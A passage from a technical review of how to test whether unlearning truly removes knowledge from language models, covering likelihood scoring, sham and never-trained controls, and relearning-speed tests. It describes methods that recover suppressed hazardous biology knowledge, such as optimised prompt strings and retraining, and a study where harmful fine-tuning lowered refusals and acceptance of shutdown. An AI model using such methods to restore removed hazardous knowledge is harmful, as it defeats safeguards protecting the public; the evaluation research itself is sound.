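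The broadest measure is loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token, on documents about the removed subject that the developer held back from unlearning. It requires no test questions, and a few hundred documents contain many tokens. But most of those tokens are ordinary words. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token document depend on the removed facts, and unlearning raises the negative log-likelihood of each by 2, the document's loss rises by only 0.04. A slight change in the model's style that added 0.04 to every token's negative log-likelihood would raise the loss by the same amount.

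Log-likelihoods have no hard floor, so they can show further losses after accuracy has reached chance. For the same reason, no fixed value marks the point where the knowledge is gone. A model that never saw the material would still assign fairly high likelihoods to some correct answers because they are short or use common words. A developer needs a control model that was never trained on the material to measure these baseline likelihoods.

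### Evidence that finer measures are more sensitive

The broadest comparison comes from model training rather than unlearning. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared standard scores such as accuracy with the negative log-likelihood per byte of the correct answer. It defined signal as the spread of scores among models trained on different data, and noise as the variation between the last few checkpoints of one training run. For models with a billion parameters, switching to likelihood raised the ratio of signal to noise from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge, a science test.

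The change also helped them predict which training data would work best. They ranked models with 150 million parameters and checked whether billion-parameter models trained on the same data ranked in the same order. Averaged over 30 benchmarks, the share of model pairs ordered correctly rose from 77.0% to 83.7%. The benefit was especially large on tasks that small models could barely do, which are the closest parallel to weak knowledge.

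When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict a larger model's score, switching to likelihood reduced the error on 73% of the benchmarks but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test. Their measure of noise also leaves out variation from the choice of test questions. Their measure of signal includes every difference between models, whether in knowledge or in style, so a high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't prove that a measure tracks knowledge.

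In a small test, Paul and colleagues wrote 50 open-ended questions about 50 computer science claims and measured the likelihood of the target answers before and after unlearning. The mean negative log-likelihood rose from 1.39 to 2.59, meaning the typical probability fell by about 70%. The median rose less, from 1.37 to 2.19, so a few answers that became very unlikely caused part of the increase in the mean.

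The rise has no reported margin of error, but it is probably real. With 50 questions, it would be statistically significant unless the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation above about 4.3, which is unlikely when the averages are so low. The experiment covers only one model and one unlearning method. It also has no matching figure for retain questions, so it can't rule out that the model became less likely to produce any answer in that style.

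They also found that unlearning one set of questions about the computer science claims lowered exact-match accuracy on a second set about the same claims by only about one point. The negative log-likelihood rose by 2.89 on the first set and by 0.57 on the second. The change on the second set therefore showed up in likelihood but barely in accuracy. Without the same measurement on unrelated questions, it is unclear whether the 0.57 increase reflects weaker knowledge of the claims or a general change in the model.

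### When scoring rules disagree

Feng and colleagues found that the scoring rule can determine whether unlearning seems to have worked. In one experiment, they trained unlearned models further to see whether their biology knowledge would return. Accuracy recovered to about the base model's level when they scored the most probable answer letter, but it didn't recover in the same way when they scored the answer texts by average log-probability. The difference was especially clear for models unlearned with NPO, a method that trains a model to disfavour the unwanted answers.

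They found a similar gap when they put a specially optimised string of text before each question. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the letter the model chose, but 26.3% when they checked its open-ended answers. Part of the higher score may come from information in the string. Guessing also earns less on open-ended answers, where it would score close to zero, so 26.3% would not be evidence of complete removal.

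A third experiment compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, on 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects. For each question, Feng and colleagues searched for a short piece of added text that would make the model give the right answer. They counted how often they found one under three definitions of a right answer:

| What counts as a right answer | Result after unlearning |
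|---|---|
| The correct letter is more probable than the other three | Success fell slightly with both methods |
| The correct letter is the most probable of all possible tokens | Success fell sharply with both methods |
| The model writes out the text of the correct answer | Success fell with RMU on biology and cybersecurity, but tended to rise with NPO |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that the models had partly stopped answering with letters. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 2%, the other three letters 2% in total, and other tokens the remaining 96%. The correct letter still has half of the probability given to letters, but it is far from the most probable token. A developer who tracked its raw probability would see a sharp drop, caused mainly by the answer format. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the four letters corrects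 for this, although the result may be erratic when the total is tiny.

Cloze scoring also changed a ranking in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. Circuit breaking looked slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions but slightly worse on cloze questions. Only the circuit-broken model regained its biology score after training on harmless text, so the cloze ranking better reflected which models still had the knowledge.

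### When the probability falls but the knowledge stays

Measuring the likelihood of one sentence can make removal look far more complete than it is. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from TOFU, in which a model learned that an invented author typically writes her books in English "to reach a global audience". Unlearning with NPO lowered the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but when asked which language the author writes in, the model still replied that she mainly writes in English.

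The paper calls this the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so lowering the probability of one sentence raises that of others, and the most likely replacements are often rewordings of the same fact. Gradient ascent caused the opposite problem. A model that had collapsed into repeating the word "always" assigned the correct answer a probability of zero, which on its own would look like perfect removal.

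Probabilities also depend on a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives the correct option 70% and the other three 10% each. If unlearning makes the model less confident in general, replacing each probability with its square root and rescaling the results to add up to one, the correct option falls to 47%. It still ranks first, so anyone who asks for the model's best answer will get the same one. A user who controls the model's sampling settings could also reverse the change.

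Low probabilities can still matter. If a model produces a dangerous answer on 6% of attempts, someone who asks 50 times has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, though they would still have to recognise it among the wrong answers. Accuracy based on the model's most probable answer would not detect this risk.

Comparing correct answers with wrong ones removes some of these distortions. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Truth Ratio that divides the probability of a paraphrased correct answer by the sum of that probability and the probability of a similarly worded wrong answer. If the two probabilities are 6% and 2%, the ratio is 0.75. If a change of style then makes both answers ten times less likely, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.6%, but the ratio stays at 0.75. A general loss of confidence still moves the ratio towards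 0.5.

### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures on models whose knowledge they controlled. They used a Llama model with one billion parameters and 400 TOFU questions about invented authors. They trained thirty copies on the facts, using the original answers, paraphrased answers or biographies, and another thirty without the facts. Some of the second thirty were trained only on the other invented authors, while the rest were also trained on either wrong answers to the 400 questions or biographies of real celebrities. They varied the learning rate and length of training in both groups, so that a good measure would have to detect the facts rather than some side effect of training.

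They call a measure faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge. The faithfulness score is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores above a randomly chosen model without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

To test robustness, they took about 400 unlearned models and kept those that were still useful and had forgotten the facts according to the measure being tested. They then compressed models to four bits per parameter, which can't add knowledge. A measure lost marks if it showed more knowledge after compression than before. Separately, they retrained models on the forgotten facts. A measure lost marks if its score recovered faster in the unlearned models than in models that had never learned the facts, because fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there.

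| Measure | What it records | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | How little of the answer the model must see before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
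| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | Overlap between the model's words and the original answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Loss-based membership test | Loss on the forget examples compared with similar unseen ones | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Raw probability scored 0.82 for faithfulness, hardly higher than the 0.79 for ROUGE, which is computed only from the words the model writes. With 30 models in each group, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so this difference could easily be chance. The measures that compare the correct answer or forget text with something else did better, at 0.95 and 0.93. But the loss-based test tied with one other measure for the lowest robustness to compression of all 12, so a developer who relied on it could pass models that still stored the knowledge.

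None of the 12 measures was multiple-choice accuracy, but *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a similar test on a model that handles both images and text. Multiple-choice accuracy had a faithfulness of 0.60 and fill-in-the-blank accuracy 0.63, compared with 0.92 for the probability of the answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a model that never learned the facts reached 0.99. This is the most direct evidence that right-or-wrong scores miss knowledge that finer measures detect, although it comes from one model and one set of invented people.

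The right-or-wrong measures were more robust, at 0.95 and 0.99 compared with 0.85 for probability. This may not be much of an advantage, because a measure that barely distinguishes models with the knowledge from models without it may also barely change when compression or retraining brings the knowledge back. Dorna and colleagues illustrate this with the extreme case of a measure that always gives the same score, which would be perfectly robust but useless. Both studies therefore combine faithfulness and robustness using a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

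Dorna and colleagues' results don't show which measure is best for detecting weak knowledge, because their models were trained on the facts five or ten times and probably learned them well. A developer whose base model scores close to the floor could repeat the experiment with models trained on each fact only once or twice. The best measure for that developer would be the one that most reliably separates these models from controls never trained on the facts, with no more forget questions than the real test has.

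## What besides removal could have lowered the score?

The usual unlearning test compares one model before and after treatment, without a comparison group. Even if the score drops too much to be chance, anything else that changed between the two tests could have contributed to the drop.

Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made Mistral-7B unlearn Python programming to create an artificial beginner for students to teach (*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*). As they applied unlearning to more questions, the model's accuracy fell from about 75% to below 50%, while the untouched base model stayed near 85%. They conclude that the fall is "directly attributable to the unlearning procedure" and that the model progressively lost the targeted knowledge.

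The base model's steady score shows that the test didn't get harder, and similar results from five random seeds make chance an unlikely explanation. But the base model didn't undergo unlearning, so its score can't rule out side effects of unlearning as a cause of the drop. The method also trained towards plausible wrong answers, so the unlearned model may now give those while still storing the right ones. Heavier unlearning lowered the score further, but it would also cause more side effects.

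| Rival cause | How it lowers the score | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed test conditions | The software, prompts or scoring differ between the two tests | Retest the untouched base model alongside the unlearned one |
| Unreadable answers | The scorer can't recognise the model's answer | Score both the written answers and the option probabilities |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Count refusals separately and score the option probabilities |
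| General damage | The model gets worse at many tasks | Retain questions and a sham control |
| Suppression | The model still stores the knowledge but doesn't show it | Retraining, compared with a never-trained control |

### Unreadable answers and refusals

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) scored WMDP's biology questions in two ways. The first used the model's written output and accepted an answer only if it began with exactly one of the letters A to D. Any other output, such as a refusal, an explanation or gibberish, received the 25% expected from guessing. The second used whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, regardless of what it wrote.

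A version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU gave a readable letter on only 40% of the questions, and about 40% of those answers were right. The researchers gave unreadable answers 25% credit, so the overall score was about 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. Nearly half of that score came from unreadable answers. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the score to about 16%, and leaving them out would have raised it to about 40%.

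Jang and colleagues see the 40% as support for the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses output. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also scored about 40% on these questions, so this score isn't evidence of hazardous knowledge. The readable answers may also come from the questions that RMU disturbed least. Across the methods they tested, Jang and colleagues found that the two ways of scoring mostly agreed, and they conclude that bad formatting generally wasn't masking knowledge the models still had. A model unlearned with another method, ELM, gave readable letters 90% of the time but scored only about 30%.

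Refusals can produce a large drop without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a base model scores 60% on a multiple-choice test, and training makes it refuse 40% of the questions at random. If refusals count as wrong, its score falls to 36%. The answer letter it gives the highest probability might still be right 60% of the time, in which case scoring those probabilities would show that refusals caused the drop.

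A model can also score lower because it has had too little practice with the test's format, although O'Brien and colleagues found that extra practice helped their filtered and unfiltered models about equally.

### Subtracting the effect of a sham procedure

Retain questions can reveal general damage. Jang and colleagues found that models unlearned with four of the tested methods, including TAR and RepNoise, still scored low on biology when the prompts changed. These models also did worse than their base models on a short version of MMLU, so a general loss of ability may explain part of the apparent success.

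However, the same damage may affect retain questions and forget questions differently. If a procedure weakens every memory slightly, a model might still answer questions about famous events but fail on obscure biology. A sham control avoids this problem because it is tested on the forget questions themselves. A developer who wants to remove hazardous biology could make one by using the same method, settings and amount of training to remove an unrelated subject, such as tax law, from another copy of the model. Any drop in that copy's biology score is an estimate of the procedure's side effects.

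If the base model scores *b*, the sham control *s* and the unlearned model *u*, the drop that remains after subtracting the sham drop is

(*b* − *u*) − (*b* − *s*) = *s* − *u*.

Subtracting the sham procedure's drop from the real procedure's drop cancels out the base model's score. If the base model scores 60%, and the score is 52% after the sham procedure and 35% after the real one, the drops are 8 and 25 points, so 17 points are specific to the target. Lucky guesses by the base model can't inflate this difference unless the two procedures disturb those guesses to different degrees.

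*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides figures for such a subtraction, although it isn't about unlearning. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and another on correct advice about the same 6,000 questions. The second copy is a sham control because it had the same amount of training without the harmful content. Kaplan measured how often each model gave the desired response in three unrelated areas.

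| Desired response | Unmodified | Correct advice (sham) | Harmful advice | Raw drop (points) | Drop minus sham drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% | 24.8 | 16.3 |
| Declines resources or powers it doesn't need | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Accepts being stopped or modified | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% | 5.6 | 2.7 |

For refusals, training on correct advice accounts for about a third of the raw drop. But this part of the test has only 35 questions, and Kaplan notes that the sham control's 8.5-point drop is within the noise. In the second row, the sham control scores slightly higher than the unmodified model, so the subtraction makes the drop larger.

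A sham control adds its own noise. If scores vary from run to run under each procedure with a standard deviation of three points, the difference between one real run and one sham run has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, no matter how many questions the test has. Averaging four runs of each would reduce that minimum to 2.1 points.

Subtracting the drop caused by a sham procedure also makes weak knowledge even harder to study. Suppose a base model scores 30%, complete removal lowers its score to 25%, and a sham procedure lowers it to 28%. Only three of the five points lost are then specific to the target. If the model guesses afresh on each test, detecting those three points takes about 3,400 questions, compared with about 1,250 for the full five-point drop.

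The subtracted drop can understate removal when the score reaches the floor. If the base model scores 60%, the sham control 50% and the unlearned model 25%, the subtracted drop is 25 points (35 minus 10). That doesn't mean the unlearned model kept some of the knowledge, because its score has reached a level where general damage can't lower it much further. The subtraction shows whether the procedure had an effect specific to its target, and the distance from the floor shows how much accuracy remains.

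The sham procedure must also be as strong as the real one, which a developer can check by testing the sham control on its own target. If accuracy on tax law hardly falls, the procedure may have been too mild to cause comparable side effects. Because its target is unrelated, the sham control can't reveal damage confined to harmless biology, so the developer still needs retain questions close to the removed subject.

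### Null tests and positive controls

A null test measures a difference that should be zero. Kaplan had each model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On questions about unneeded resources and powers, the two scores typically differed by about three points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 models and settings, which is the 5% expected by chance.

For a model that always picks its most probable answer, a developer could instead change the order of the options, or compare two sham controls made with different random seeds. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points between servers. A developer who tests the unlearned model in a later month than the base model should therefore retest the base model alongside it.

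A positive control checks whether the test can detect a real change. Kaplan created changes of different strengths by varying the share of harmful answers in the training data. When 75% were harmful and step-by-step reasoning was switched on, the model sought unneeded resources and powers only 1.2 points more often than the sham control. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30.4 points. Testing only with reasoning on would have missed a large change in the model.

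For unlearning, the natural positive control is a model that never encountered the knowledge and so certainly lacks it. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one known training example at a time. They then used a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's responses whether an example was in its training data. The test missed many of these deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when the researchers gave it more of the model's internal activity, and it never detected some of the others.

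An unchanged test result is weak evidence that unlearning failed, unless the same test can detect a known removal. This matters most when the base model knew little, because even complete removal then barely changes the score. Luo and colleagues also prove that partial deletion can pass some tests for complete deletion. To guard against this, a developer could include a control model trained without half of the material.

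### Testing for suppressed knowledge

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal in terms of what the model stores. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed this fact, the model's weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as if the organization had been founded in 1949. A low score can't establish that the weights meet this definition.

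Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned facts into groups that shared as little information as possible, then retrained the unlearned model on some groups and tested it on another. Because learning the retrained facts shouldn't help with the tested ones, a large recovery on the tested group would suggest that the model had stored those facts all along.

Researchers tested three unlearning methods on historical dates, academic questions, a reduced version of WMDP and invented birthdays. When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retain questions by at most 5%, the unlearned models, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

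Two controls support their interpretation. The first was a model that had never learned the invented birthdays. After the same retraining, it scored at most 31.2% on four-option questions, which is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing to be chance, especially as it was the best of several results. The second was a model that certainly still stored the birthdays, because Deeb and Roger had taught them to one half of its layers and then applied unlearning only to the other half. Unlearning lowered its score to 32%, and retraining raised it to 92%. The test therefore distinguished missing knowledge from hidden knowledge.

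The 88% figure is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80%, an 88% ratio means that the unlearned model scores 70.4%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the recovered share is about 83%. The error is much larger when the original score is close to 25%. If the original model scores 30% and the unlearned model retains none of the tested knowledge and scores 25%, the raw ratio is still 83%, even though the recovered share is zero. Developers should subtract the score expected from guessing before dividing, and shouldn't rely on the ratio when the original score is close to that level.

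Failing to recover the facts wouldn't prove they were gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not bring back the rest. Their test also requires facts that are independent of each other, which rules out broad skills such as programming.

### Removable modules, filtering and unlearning

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), from the AI companies AE Studio and Anthropic, made a more direct comparison in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained 800-million-parameter models on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject and directs much of what the model learns about that subject into its module, so deleting the module should delete the knowledge.

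They compared this with filtering and with an unlearning method called MaxEnt. They measured knowledge by how well each model predicted text on a subject. To make the results easier to interpret, they expressed each score as the fraction of training that a model taught everything had needed to reach the same level. A score of 1 means the tested model predicts the text as well as that model did at the end of training, and 0.5 means it does only as well as that model did halfway through.

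Filtering, deleting modules and unlearning all made the models worse at predicting text on the removed subjects. The researchers then gave every model the same small amount of retraining on those subjects. The unlearned model recovered to near the level of the model trained on everything, while the filtered models and those with deleted modules recovered much less. Without the retraining test, the knowledge suppressed in the unlearned model would have appeared to be removed.

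Roland and colleagues also controlled for format. Most of the specialised text came from scientific papers, so a model might predict it badly just because it had seen few papers. They therefore included papers on other subjects, prepared in the same way, in every model's general training.

Zero would be the wrong standard for this test. In an experiment with children's stories, a filtered model reached 0.65 on stories about deadlines although its training data contained none, because stories on different topics share much of their language. A GRAM model without the deadline module reached 0.61.

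The researchers also tested imperfect filtering by removing the labels from half the training data. The filtered models learned the forbidden subjects from the unlabelled half and reached 0.85 on average, compared with 0.60 for GRAM.

These results concern text prediction rather than question answering. Roland and colleagues expect more retraining to partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

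### Can the test teach the answers?

Retraining can also give a model information it didn't have. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's facts about invented authors existed. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge to recover. It may have learned patterns in how the questions were written, or become better at multiple-choice tests.

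Deeb and Roger's model hardly improved on questions about invented birthdays because one person's random birth year gives no clue to another's. The risk of teaching the answers is probably higher for real biology, where one fact often helps explain another, than for random dates.

Feng and colleagues argue that even a prompt can contain answers. In an earlier study, researchers had searched for and found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing one of four options takes two bits of information, so storing the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could have contained the answers.

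They then trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, and used this copy to find a string. When they put the string before each question, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is suggestive, but the string may have brought out knowledge the original model already had. A second string, found with a copy that hadn't memorised the answers, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

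Feng and colleagues recommend measuring how much information a test adds and setting a limit, which they call an "injection budget". Researchers can measure the effect of that information directly with a never-trained control. Suppose the same retraining raises an unlearned model's score from 27% to 60% and a never-trained control's from 27% to 35%. About 8 points of the unlearned model's 33-point gain probably came from information the test added, and the other 25 are evidence of knowledge the model had kept.

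### Measuring what remains by the speed of relearning

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that people can't report. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and counted how much work it took to learn them again. The savings are the share of the original work that he no longer needed:

(work to learn − work to relearn) / work to learn.

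If a list took 20 repetitions to learn the first time and 12 the second, the savings are 40%. In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson used savings to look for very weak memories, and found them even for items that people could no longer recognise.

An unlearned model's relearning time should be compared with the time a control model never trained on the same facts needs to learn them. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time means little without this control, because some facts are easy for any model to learn. They also note that some methods deliberately make a model hard to retrain, which could hide the time saved by any remaining knowledge. A developer could check for this by measuring how quickly both models learn unrelated new facts.

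Savings in relearning can appear even when a score has reached the floor. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. In one example, a model's accuracy at predicting German fell to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% it would get without useful information from the audio. Yet models trained this way relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never learned it. They were also faster than models that had started with a related language, so general experience with similar sounds doesn't fully explain the advantage.

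Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for individual facts in a small language model. The model learned one group of invented facts, such as which answer belonged to which name. For a second group, it saw the same names, answers and sentence formats but never the correct pairing. For a third group, it learned a wrong answer. Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 unrelated facts so that it partly forgot the first ones.

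When Zhou taught the model the correct answers again, it improved faster on the facts it had once known. This happened with all three random seeds, and Zhou estimates that relearning a fact took about 18% less training than learning a new one. The model had no such advantage on facts for which it had first learned a wrong answer, so practice with similar questions doesn't explain the result.

However, the model hadn't completely forgotten the facts. Before relearning, the odds it gave to the correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high for facts it had once learned as for facts it had only seen in pieces. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. Harsher training almost closed the gap but damaged the model so badly that it stopped working, so Zhou couldn't test whether savings outlast complete forgetting.

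Zhou's design also suggests a cheaper alternative to training a second model from scratch. Before unlearning, a developer could teach the base model one set of invented facts and show it only the names and answers from a matching set. After applying unlearning to both sets, the developer could compare how quickly the model learns each one. The second set would serve as a control because the model had never been taught its facts, and since both sets are tested in the same model, general damage or resistance to retraining should affect them alike. If the model learned the first set faster, that would show that the method had left traces of those facts. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence about hazardous biology, which the model had learned from many documents over a much longer period.
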